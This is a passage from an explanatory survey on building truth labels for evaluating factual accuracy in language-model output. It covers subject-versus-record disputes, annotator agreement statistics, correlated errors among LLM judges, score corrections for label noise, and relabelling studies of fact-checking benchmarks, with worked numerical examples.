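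Unlike Renze's rule, the law doesn't rank the subject's word above the record. Schrems can't replace a correct birth date with one he prefers, because his right covers only inaccurate data. If he and OpenAI disagree about whether the data is inaccurate, someone has to look at evidence.

With a language model, there may be no record to inspect. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) covers a separate complaint, from someone who wanted a copy of any of their personal data that OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI replied that it does not index its training data by person. It could search for an email address, and did not find the complainant's, but said such a search would not find everything about them. A person can therefore prove that a statement is false without learning which document, if any, it came from.

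Correcting the output may not correct the model. ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer after an update that let it search the web, but noyb told reporters that the false information was still in the system, according to Dawn (2025). Staufer and Morehouse found that 72% of participants in their study of names and personal attributes wanted control over what models associate with their names.

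If the same sentence about Holmen had appeared on Wikipedia, he would not have had to prove anything. Editors must immediately remove damaging statements about living people that have no good source, and anyone who wants to keep such a statement must find a source for it. This policy is sound for a publisher, but an evaluator has a harder job because a lack of support doesn't justify labeling a claim false.

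### Whose label to keep

The best argument for putting records first is that other people can check them. Someone who has never met Oskelund and has no reason to trust her can check a register of degrees next year and find the same answer. Often a clerk with no stake in the result made the entry at the time, before anyone's memory could fade. This argument applies to degrees, jobs, prizes and court judgments. It is much weaker for a newspaper profile written twenty years later, and it doesn't apply at all to a web page that copied its facts from somewhere else.

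The argument for trusting the person described over the record is that records are often incomplete, out of date or about another person. Marit Oskelund knows whether a record refers to her or to someone with the same name, where she worked last week, and whether there are beehives in her garden. Requiring a published source for such facts would leave claims about most ordinary people unlabeled. She has less of an advantage over the record when the claim is about the distant past, her own merits or someone else.

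A single order of precedence for a whole biography will therefore give some wrong answers. Here are five ways in which Oskelund might disagree with a document:

| The document | Oskelund's answer | Label to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The library catalogue dates her doctorate to 2009 | It was 2008 | The catalogue's, unless she can produce a certificate with the earlier date |
| A web page lists her as the owner of a dental clinic | That's another Marit Oskelund | Hers |
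| A local newspaper reports that she keeps bees | She never has | Hers, since the reporter probably relied on what somebody said |
| Her resignation letter gives family reasons | She left over a funding dispute | The letter's for what she told the institute; hers, with less confidence, for why she left |
| A university panel found that she had falsified data | She did nothing wrong | The panel's for what it decided; whether she did it depends on the panel's evidence |

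In the first row, one date may be for the thesis defence and the other for the degree. The evaluator should look for that kind of explanation before rejecting either date. In the last two rows, the document and Oskelund appear to contradict each other, but splitting the claim resolves part of the conflict, as it did with Roth and his critics.

Who decides which labels to review also matters. If Oskelund reads the finished labels and appeals the ones that bother her, she will probably notice when a true claim that reflects well on her is marked false, but she may let a flattering error pass. Both raise the model's score. An evaluator can avoid this by writing the rules before anyone sees the labels, then applying them to every conflict and to a random sample of the claims on which Oskelund and the documents agree.

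It helps to keep both labels when the person and the record disagree. Suppose a biography of Oskelund has 20 claims, and she and the documents disagree about three. If she marks all three true and the documents contradict them, the text might score 75% by her labels and 60% by the documents. Reporting both scores shows readers how much the result depends on the evaluator's choice between them.

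## How annotators' agreement becomes a label

An evaluator who relies on several annotators, rather than on the person a text describes, has to combine their answers into one truth label per claim. They usually report how well the annotators agreed as evidence that the labels are good.

### From guidelines to a verdict

Researchers usually write guidelines, have at least two people label each claim independently, measure how often they agree, and settle the remaining differences by vote or discussion. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) followed a careful version of this procedure for 94 ChatGPT answers. Its ten annotators, from master's students to professors, already knew fact-checking and worked in pairs. A program found five web passages for each claim. Each annotator first decided alone whether the passages supported the claim and whether it was true. The partners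 then discussed their differences. If they couldn't agree, a third person joined the discussion, and if that didn't help, the team discarded the case.

Of the 661 claims worth checking, the annotators found 159 false. For a third of the claims, the five passages weren't enough, and the annotators had to search for more evidence themselves. They never settled 30 claims, some of which concerned private details such as a person's preferences. More discussion wouldn't have helped with these. Discarding disputed claims also leaves a set that is easier to label than the claims a model actually writes.

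*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark that labelled the sentences of each answer by vote, which is quicker than discussion. Two annotators first labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. Each answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one unsupported sentence was enough to fail it.

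In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues combined the labels of three crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) both by majority vote and by a strict rule under which a single objection fails the text. Suppose each of three annotators notices a real error 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound claim 5% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote then catches 65% of the errors, while the strict rule catches 94%. But the strict rule fails 14% of the sound claims, compared with less than 1% for the majority vote. The strict rule therefore works best when someone has time to review the objections.

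### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement:

Pₒ = number of claims with the same label from both annotators ÷ number of all claims

This can be high even if the annotators haven't read anything. Two people who each mark a random 90% of claims as true will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ = (A's share of "true" × B's share of "true") + (A's share of "false" × B's share of "false")

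Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if A and B used each label as often as they do now, but at random. The top of the fraction is how far they beat chance, and the bottom is how far they could have beaten it. Here are two batches of 100 claims:

| | Few false claims | Many false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both say true | 80 | 45 |
| Both say false | 5 | 40 |
| A says true, B says false | 10 | 10 |
| A says false, B says true | 5 | 5 |
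| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the first batch, A calls 90 claims true and B calls 85 true, so

Pₑ = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

In the second batch, A calls 55 claims true and B calls 50 true, so

Pₑ = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

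The annotators disagree on 15 claims in each batch. When false claims are rare, however, chance alone produces 78% agreement, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 22 points. The 15 disagreements remove most of that margin.

The lower kappa in the first batch reflects a real weakness in a benchmark meant to find false claims, even though the annotators were no more careless than in the second. The first batch had 20 claims that at least one annotator called false, and the annotators agreed on only five of them. The second had 55 such claims, and they agreed on 40.

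AC1, another coefficient, uses an estimate of chance agreement that depends much less on how rare the errors are. It is 0.81 for the first batch and 0.70 for the second. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports both coefficients for a comparison of GPT-4o's labels with a human annotator's. GPT-4o and the annotator agreed on 91.1% of the items, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.82, so an uneven mix of labels hadn't distorted the result. When the two coefficients differ widely, the evaluator should publish the four counts.

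Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators. It averages agreement over all pairs of labels for a claim, so "true, true, false" counts as one-third agreement. It estimates chance agreement from the overall share of each label. Different people can label different claims, as long as every claim gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, and it can treat "accurate" against "somewhat accurate" as a smaller disagreement than "accurate" against "extremely inaccurate".

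The evaluator should calculate any of these statistics before the annotators discuss their labels. Two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues had a kappa of 0.49 when they worked alone and 0.85 after they had discussed their differences. The discussion produced agreement, but we can't tell from the second figure whether one expert spotted a mistake or simply gave way. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), which describes a dataset of Arabic questions and answers, reports a pre-adjudication kappa of 0.92 between the experts who first labelled the answers and the reviewers who checked them. But the reviewers also checked the experts' written explanations. If they read an explanation before deciding on the label, they may have found the expert's label easier to accept.

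### Why annotators disagree

The three causes that Bowman and Dahl distinguish call for different remedies. Take these claims about Oskelund:

- **Carelessness.** "She took her doctorate in 2008." The library catalogue agrees, but one annotator reads the line below and marks the claim false.
- **Unclear guidelines.** "She has published 37 papers." A database lists 37 journal articles and four preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before review. The guidelines don't explain whether preprints count.
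- **Legitimate difference of interpretation.** "She pioneered the use of drones in soil surveys." All the annotators find that she was the third person to publish on the subject. Some think that makes her a pioneer, and others don't.

A majority vote corrects most careless mistakes. If three annotators each slip on 5% of claims, independently of one another, at least two will slip on the same claim less than 1% of the time.

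On the claim about the number of papers, the vote shows only which reading was more common among the three annotators, and another three might reverse it. The evaluator has to decide whether preprints count and then have the claim relabelled. On the claim about drones, the vote shows how most of these annotators use the word "pioneered", but not that the others made a mistake.

Lack of knowledge can also look like carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, an annotator with medical training twice correctly labels the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, while one without gets it wrong both times. In the second, a tired annotator is right once and wrong once about whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A majority vote usually fixes a slip like the tired annotator's,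 but two uninformed annotators would outvote the informed one on the vitamin D claim.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a second round of judgments to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a checker does with a source and a claim. They explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's labels and explanations with the names removed and judged whether each explanation made sense.

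In one pair, the first sentence says a price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second says it is up to $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5. On a second look, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted it.

For 188 of the 500 pairs, at least one annotator did not stand by one of their own answers. Removing those answers raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good part of the disagreement had been error. But the pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary factual claims should produce less disagreement, both from error and from differences in judgment.

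### One verdict or the whole spread

Under a majority vote, a claim that annotators accept three to two gets the same label as one they accept unanimously. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which this is considered a waste, because the split can contain useful information. An evaluator can instead keep the share of annotators who chose each label.

Suppose five annotators unanimously accept three of the four claims in a short biography of Oskelund, and accept the claim about drones by three votes to two. By majority vote, the text scores 100%. If each claim counts in proportion to the votes for it, the text scores 90%, and readers can trace the missing 10% to the claim about drones.

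Experiments suggest that it is often useful to keep the spread of annotators' labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels for each of a set of picture-sentence pairs that originally had one label each. Of the sentences originally labeled as supported by the picture, 23% now had a majority for "neutral", meaning that the picture neither supports nor contradicts them, as did 15% of those originally labeled as contradicted. Changes between support and contradiction were rare. Some of the original labels may have been mistakes, but the pattern suggests that annotators have the most trouble deciding whether a source either supports or contradicts a claim at all. In factuality evaluation, that decision distinguishes unsupported claims from false ones.

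Chew and colleagues also analysed the labels from the experiment with second looks. The annotators differed consistently in how readily they accepted other people's explanations, and some pairs accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues conclude that, for this task, keeping the spread of labels probably represents the data better than a single verdict. But they had only four annotators, and they acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad habit, such as looking for matching words.

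Chew and colleagues don't recommend this for every task. When annotators disagree mainly because some items are difficult, they consider it reasonable to assume one shared truth. Many claims in a biography are like this. If three annotators date Oskelund's doctorate to 2008 and two date it to 2009, the split shows that the date was hard to find or that somebody was careless. That is a good reason to look again, but the final label for the claim that she took it in 2008 should be "true" or "false", not "60% true".

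For the claim about drones, the evaluator could keep the annotators' split vote or ask a more definite question, such as whether she was the first to publish. Releasing every annotator's labels with the verdict helps with both kinds of claim, because readers can then combine the votes another way if they prefer.

### High agreement on wrong labels

If agreement is good evidence of truth, labels with very high agreement should hold up when other people check them using other methods. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested this with summaries of short stories. The judges had not written the stories, unlike in the other study Subbiah led, where writers judged summaries of their own work.

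The researchers took 32 stories from Reddit, most of them less than a page long, and had three models summarise each one, which gave 96 summaries. Annotators had to decide whether everything in a summary was consistent with the story, leaving aside commentary on its themes. All the evidence was in front of them, so missing records couldn't cause mistakes. Three groups judged the summaries:

| Judges | Method | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries passed |
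|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers from the website Upwork | Labelled each sentence and gave a reason for each objection | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| Three of the researchers | Labelled each summary, then discussed it until they agreed | 0.27 before discussion | 55% |
| Three other freelancers | Labelled each summary after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4 | 0.23 | 32% |

The first group failed a summary if at least two of its three annotators objected to the same sentence. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.85 "almost perfect", and Subbiah and colleagues note that people would normally treat labels with this much agreement as ground truth.

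The researchers found the task much harder. At first, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, while three people labelling by coin toss would all agree on 25%. Their labelling and discussion took about ten hours. In the end, they failed 19 summaries that the first group had passed and passed 11 that the first group had failed.

GPT-4's lists helped the third group find errors that both other groups had missed. For example, one summary said that the same man turned the main character down and insulted her, but in the story the man's husband insulted her. The lists also led the freelancers to accept errors that didn't exist. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling a character a victim of a curse, and the freelancers agreed because the curse was aimed at her father. She suffers from it too, so the summary was right. Subbiah and colleagues therefore reviewed this group's objections and removed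 the invalid ones.

They then combined the three sets of labels, failing a summary if any group had found an error that remained after this review. Only 36 of the 96 summaries (37.5%) passed. The first group had passed 61, so the other groups found errors in 25 that it had passed. In one of those 25, the story's narrator says of a woman that "Her heart was mine". He means this literally, since he kills her and eats her heart, but the summary describes him as dreaming of finding love.

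Agreement can be this high even when labels are wrong, because annotators who overlook the same detail all mark the sentence as consistent, and this counts as agreement. Also, the annotators labelled individual sentences, while the final verdict was about whole summaries. If each of the 25 summaries had one sentence with a missed error, the first group was wrong about only 5% of the dataset's 500-plus sentences, but that was enough to give 26% of the summaries the wrong label.

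The drop from 63.5% to 37.5% probably overstates how much the first group missed. Adding another group's objections can only lower the share of summaries that pass, and the researchers who reviewed the disputed errors had also labelled the summaries. Some of their objections are debatable. In one story, a small terrier believes his name is Tomorrow because a girl once said the word to him warmly. The researchers failed a summary for calling him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", which many readers would accept. Even if half of the 25 cases were as debatable, the first group would still have passed about a dozen faulty summaries with near-perfect agreement.

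Stories also depend on hints and double meanings. Annotators are less likely to overlook a wrong date in a biography when the right one is in front of them, so these error rates don't carry over directly to factual claims.

### Experts and crowd workers

Before the main experiment, Subbiah and colleagues compared Upwork with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Four workers from each site gave every summary a single verdict, and a summary passed if at least three approved. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers 64% and the researchers 45%.

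These percentages appear to cover only the 33 summaries from the older models, since the researchers passed 55% of all 96. Under the final combined labels, eight of those 33 (24%) pass. An evaluator could have reported a score of 97%, 64%, 45% or 24% for the same summaries, depending on who checked them.

Nahum and colleagues also found that Mechanical Turk labels were poor, but in their study low agreement was a clear sign of the problem. They gave 400 texts from four datasets to three workers each, and asked whether each text was consistent with its source. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time, compared with about 57% expected by chance, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.07. This was after the researchers had thrown out obviously bad answers. They had set few requirements for the workers, and more selective recruitment might have given better labels.

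Measuring agreement might not have revealed a problem with the ratings of the story summaries. The four Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries between them, so they must have agreed with one another most of the time.

Crowd workers may also lean towards approval in general. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave conversations higher average ratings than experts did on 18 of 21 measures of empathy. Judging empathy is very different from checking facts, but the Mechanical Turk workers also leaned towards approval. If all the workers share this tendency, recruiting more of them won't remove it.

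*Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes research that compares annotators with expert labels rather than with one another. This is a better test when the experts are reliable. But the researchers who judged the stories missed errors that freelancers caught, and the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study initially agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.49. Those experts were labeling difficult cases, in which language models had disagreed with the original label, but evaluators need experts most for such cases.

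*Beyond Agreement* also points out that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had kappas of 0.71 and 0.75 in that study, close to the experts' figure after discussion. But these kappas measure each model's agreement with itself under four wordings of the same instructions, so a model that made the same mistakes every time would score 1. The kappa among four different models was 0.52.

### LLM judges with shared errors

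Using several different models as judges should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people.

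A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

To express this as a number of votes, Kohli measured the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The average was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes with the same value is

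effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges count as only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most closely matched errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

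Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the 100 people were divided on many items. But shared errors were also common on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and on those items the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. The result was similar on a different task that had fixed right answers.

Human annotators share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset. This is better than the result for models, but a unanimous human panel is still weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

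*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made some of the same errors. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The data couldn't show why. The judges might all read instructions too literally, or have learned the same habits in training, and some of the human labels might be in doubt.

An evaluator can make agreement more informative by having annotators use different sources. The partners in Wang and colleagues' study started with the same five passages, so an error in those passages could have misled both. If one annotator checks Oskelund's doctorate in the library catalogue and another asks the university, their agreement is evidence about the doctorate as well as about how carefully they read.

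The evaluator can also measure directly how many errors the annotators miss. Suppose the evaluator takes 50 claims known to be true, changes a date or a name in each to make it false, and mixes them in with the rest. If the annotators mark 15 of the altered claims as true, they probably miss around 30% of errors of that kind, even if their kappa is 0.85.

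## How wrong and disputed labels change benchmark results

When annotators miss errors, the benchmark contains wrong labels, and evaluators score every system against them. The effect on the scores depends on how many labels are wrong and, even more, on which ones.

### Random errors

Take a test in which a system marks each claim as true or false, and the evaluator counts an answer as right if it matches the truth label. Let a be the system's true accuracy and e the label error rate. Assume for now that the wrong labels fall at random, so the system is no more likely to make mistakes on those claims than on others. An answer can match the label in two ways:

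- The system and the label are both right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the claims.
- The system and the label are both wrong, which happens on a share (1 − a)e. With only two possible answers, they then agree.

Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 8% of the labels are wrong, the results are:

| True accuracy | Calculation | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 × 0.92 + 0.00 × 0.08 | 92.0% |
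| 95% | 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 | 87.8% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 | 83.6% |

The perfect system loses eight points because its correct answers are marked wrong wherever the labels are wrong. The systems stay in the correct order, but the gaps between them are multiplied by 1 − 2e (0.84 here), so a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.2. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance, so an evaluator who tests two systems on the same claims needs about 1.4 times as many claims (1 ÷ 0.84²) to detect the difference.

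When a question has many possible answers, the second term is close to zero. For example, if the label gives the wrong birth year, a system that is also wrong will usually give a different year from the label.

### Errors shared with the labels

Wrong labels do much more harm when a system makes the same mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a system also makes 80 errors, 60 of them on the claims with wrong labels:

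| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 900 claims, counted as right | 20 claims, counted as wrong |
| System wrong | 20 claims, counted as wrong | 60 claims, counted as right |

The system's true accuracy is 92%, but it scores 96.0%. It ranks above both the system with a true accuracy of 95%, which scores 87.8%, and the perfect system.

By chance, only six or seven of the system's errors would have fallen on the wrong labels. But an overlap far smaller than 60 is enough to change the ranking. With 20 shared errors, the system scores 88.0%, which already puts it ahead of the better one.

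This can happen when a model was trained on the same web page that the annotators consulted, or when an LLM judge assigned the labels and a similar model is tested. Kohli's nine judges showed that models from different companies can make closely matching errors. If an evaluator knows that about 8% of the labels are wrong, a system that scores well above 92% must be repeating some of the labels' mistakes.

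### Why the problem grows as models improve

Go back to random errors at a rate of 8%, and look only at the answers that the evaluator counts as wrong:

| True accuracy | Real mistakes per 1,000 claims | Right answers counted as wrong | Share of counted errors that come from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 368 | 48 | 12% |
| 90% | 92 | 72 | 44% |
| 95% | 46 | 76 | 62% |
| 99% | 9 | 79 | 90% |

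A researcher who reads through the 60% system's failures will learn about its weaknesses, but most of the failures recorded for the 99% system are mistakes by the annotators.

Labelling errors can also distort measured hallucination rates, and the effect is easier to see when errors on true and false claims are treated separately. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims, of which 1% are false. If the labelling correctly flags 80% of the false claims but also flags 3% of the true ones, it produces 80 correct flags and 297 mistaken ones. The measured rate is then 3.8%, almost four times the real one.

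If the next version of the model makes half as many false claims, the measured rate falls only from 3.8% to 3.4%. A model that made no false claims would still have a measured rate of 3%.

For a bad model, the measured error rate is too low. If 40% of its claims are false, the labelling flags 32% of all claims correctly and 1.8% by mistake, for a measured rate of 33.8%. With these labelling error rates, the bias changes direction when 13% of the claims are false. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the general result that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. They warn that some reported improvements may come from these errors rather than from better models.

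### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows how often the labelling goes wrong can work backwards. Let f be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the labelling catches, and w the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × f + w × (1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = (measured rate − w) ÷ (s − w)

In the example, (3.77% − 3%) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 1%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes s is greater than w. If labelling flags true claims as often as false ones, it can't be used to estimate how many claims are false.

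Finding s and w is difficult. Someone has to label a sample of claims much more carefully, and the evaluator then compares the ordinary labels with the careful ones. Suppose this sample has 200 true claims. The ordinary labelling should flag about six of them, but it could easily flag four or eight by chance. Four would give a corrected rate of 2.3%, and eight would give −0.3%, which is impossible.

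Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the 1% rate to within half a point would take about 7,400 carefully labelled true claims, even with unlimited ordinary labels. An evaluator could get the same precision by carefully labelling about 1,500 of the model's claims directly and ignoring the ordinary labels. The correction is therefore inefficient for a very accurate model. It works much better when errors are common. If 40% of the claims were false, it would need only about half as many careful labels as the direct method.

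The correction also divides by s − w, so a small difference magnifies errors in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference with Mistral Large judging answers to biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 makes those errors about eleven times as large.

Those two figures also show that a judge can be much more accurate on one model's claims than on another's. An evaluator who measures s and w on one model and reuses them for the next may rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose 2% of model A's claims are false and 1% of model B's, but B writes in a more roundabout way and the judge flags 5% of its true claims, compared with 3% of A's. The measured rates are 4.5% for A and 5.8% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 2.0% for A and 3.6% for B, so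 B's rate of false claims appears to be almost twice A's when it is actually half. Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data, with a confidence interval that wrongly excluded the true value.

Evaluators nevertheless have to reuse error rates to some extent, because the correction is meant to avoid checking everything. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers' comments are similar. The error rates come from 164 pairs of comments, and the correction covers 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true rate of false matches could be from under 1% to about 9%. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty but assume that the error rates are the same across the whole collection.

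Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested the correction on text from six systems, which human annotators had already labelled. They measured the error rates of an automatic checker on one system's output and used them to correct its results for the other five. The table shows how far the estimated rates of unsupported claims were from the human ones, in percentage points:

| Type of text | No correction | With the correction | With a tuned cutoff |
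|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made three of the four estimates worse. It did the most harm when the calibration came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the fewest unsupported claims. The average error for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was then 65.6 points. With so few unsupported claims, the evaluator can hardly tell how many the checker catches, and if the estimate of s is close to w, the corrected estimate can be almost anything.

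The tuned cutoff in the last column was more reliable. This checker gives each claim a score, and Godbole and Jia moved the cutoff for "supported" until the checker's total matched the human total on the calibration system. A judge that returns only a verdict has no cutoff to adjust this way.

Godbole and Jia also show that a checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the direction of its bias. Two checkers were equally accurate on summaries of interviews, but one underestimated the rate of unsupported claims by about 12 points and the other overestimated it by about 11. Across eight datasets, the two best checkers got 20% and 26% of comparisons between systems wrong. These mistakes were less serious than they sound, because the checkers never picked the significantly worse system as the winner. They either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one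 that was there.

### Repairing fact-checking benchmarks

Researchers use benchmarks to choose automatic checkers and then use the checkers to score other models. A wrong label in such a benchmark can therefore affect those models' scores too.

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of wrong labels in AggreFact, a collection of news summaries labelled for whether the article supports them. The paper examined 101 summaries that were labelled consistent but that GPT-4 judged inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error that the original annotators had missed. At least 6% of the labels were wrong, and the true figure could be higher because the paper did not look for errors that GPT-4 had also missed. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.4 points below an older, specialised checker, a gap that wrong labels could easily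 explain.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, went further and measured what happens to the rankings after a repair. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each a statement paired with a document that may or may not support it. Four large language models labelled every example. Where at least one of them disagreed with the human label, three LLM judges examined its reasoning. This left 344 examples for people to read. Two of the researchers read each one, which took about four minutes, and they reached these conclusions:

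- 117 examples (6.7% of the 1,749) had the wrong label.
- 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.
- In the other 68, the label was right and the model was wrong.

In one ambiguous example, the article mentions "United" and the statement mentions the "Red Devils". People who follow English football know that both names mean Manchester United, but the article doesn't include that information. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they reviewed many of them again to separate mistakes from real ambiguity.

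Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and rescored nine checkers. The score is an F1 for each of the two labels, averaged:

| Checker | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
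| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

The other three kept their places. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, dropped from second to fifth. Before the repair, a developer might have chosen it over o1, which scored four points higher afterward.

However, the corrections may also favour large language models. People reviewed an example only if the verdict of at least one of four large models differed from its label, so a wrong label that matched all four verdicts stayed in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues sensibly left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 and the other large models in it may well make some of the same mistakes. MiniCheck is less similar to the four and probably benefited less from this way of selecting examples. Checking a random sample of the other 1,405 examples would have shown roughly how many wrong labels remained.

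The same selection explains a result that Seo and colleagues found puzzling. On the 159 ambiguous examples, scored against the original labels, o1 got only 9.4, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5 and MiniCheck got 30.9. Random guessing would have scored around 50. An example could enter this set only if a strong model had given a different label and a good argument for it. Other strong models would be likely to give a different label too, so a low score on these examples isn't a sign of poor checking.

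In total, about 16% of the examples were wrong or ambiguous, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original 14 benchmarks. A language model had already discarded about 42% of the examples because their statements were unverifiable or ambiguous, and the researchers had balanced the numbers of supported and unsupported statements.

### Disputed labels in conversations

In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) found even more disagreement when they relabelled chatbot replies from four older datasets. A program split 227 replies into claims, and three linguistics students checked each claim against a reference text. The students agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832), but their verdicts differed from the original labels on 60 replies (26.4%). In 52 of those, the students found something they couldn't verify in a reply that had originally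 been accepted. A checker that matched the students perfectly would therefore have scored 73.6% on the original labels.

In 34 of the 52 disputed replies, the students found a claim that the reference text contradicted or didn't support. The other 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements, such as a chatbot naming its favourite painter. Lewis and colleagues think earlier annotators often treated opinions as factually correct, but those annotators may have reasonably read their instructions as allowing harmless opinions.

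Even the 34 replies don't necessarily contain false claims. Of the 888 claims the students labelled, 213 lacked evidence and only 8 contradicted the reference. Valjakka and colleagues had already shown how much labels can change when evaluators confuse a lack of evidence with falsehood.

The 26.4% shouldn't be read as a label error rate for the older datasets. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their different instructions may explain part of it, and that splitting a reply into claims may have made the students check more carefully. They also deliberately included some conversations with contradictions and some in which the chatbot declined to answer, because both were rare, so a random sample might have produced less disagreement.

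### What SimpleQA Verified removed

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if two people had independently arrived at the same answer. They then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person, whose answers an automatic grader marked wrong 56 times. Wei and colleagues read all 56 cases:

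| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The grader was wrong | 15 |
| The third person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third person misread their own source | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real problem | 28 |

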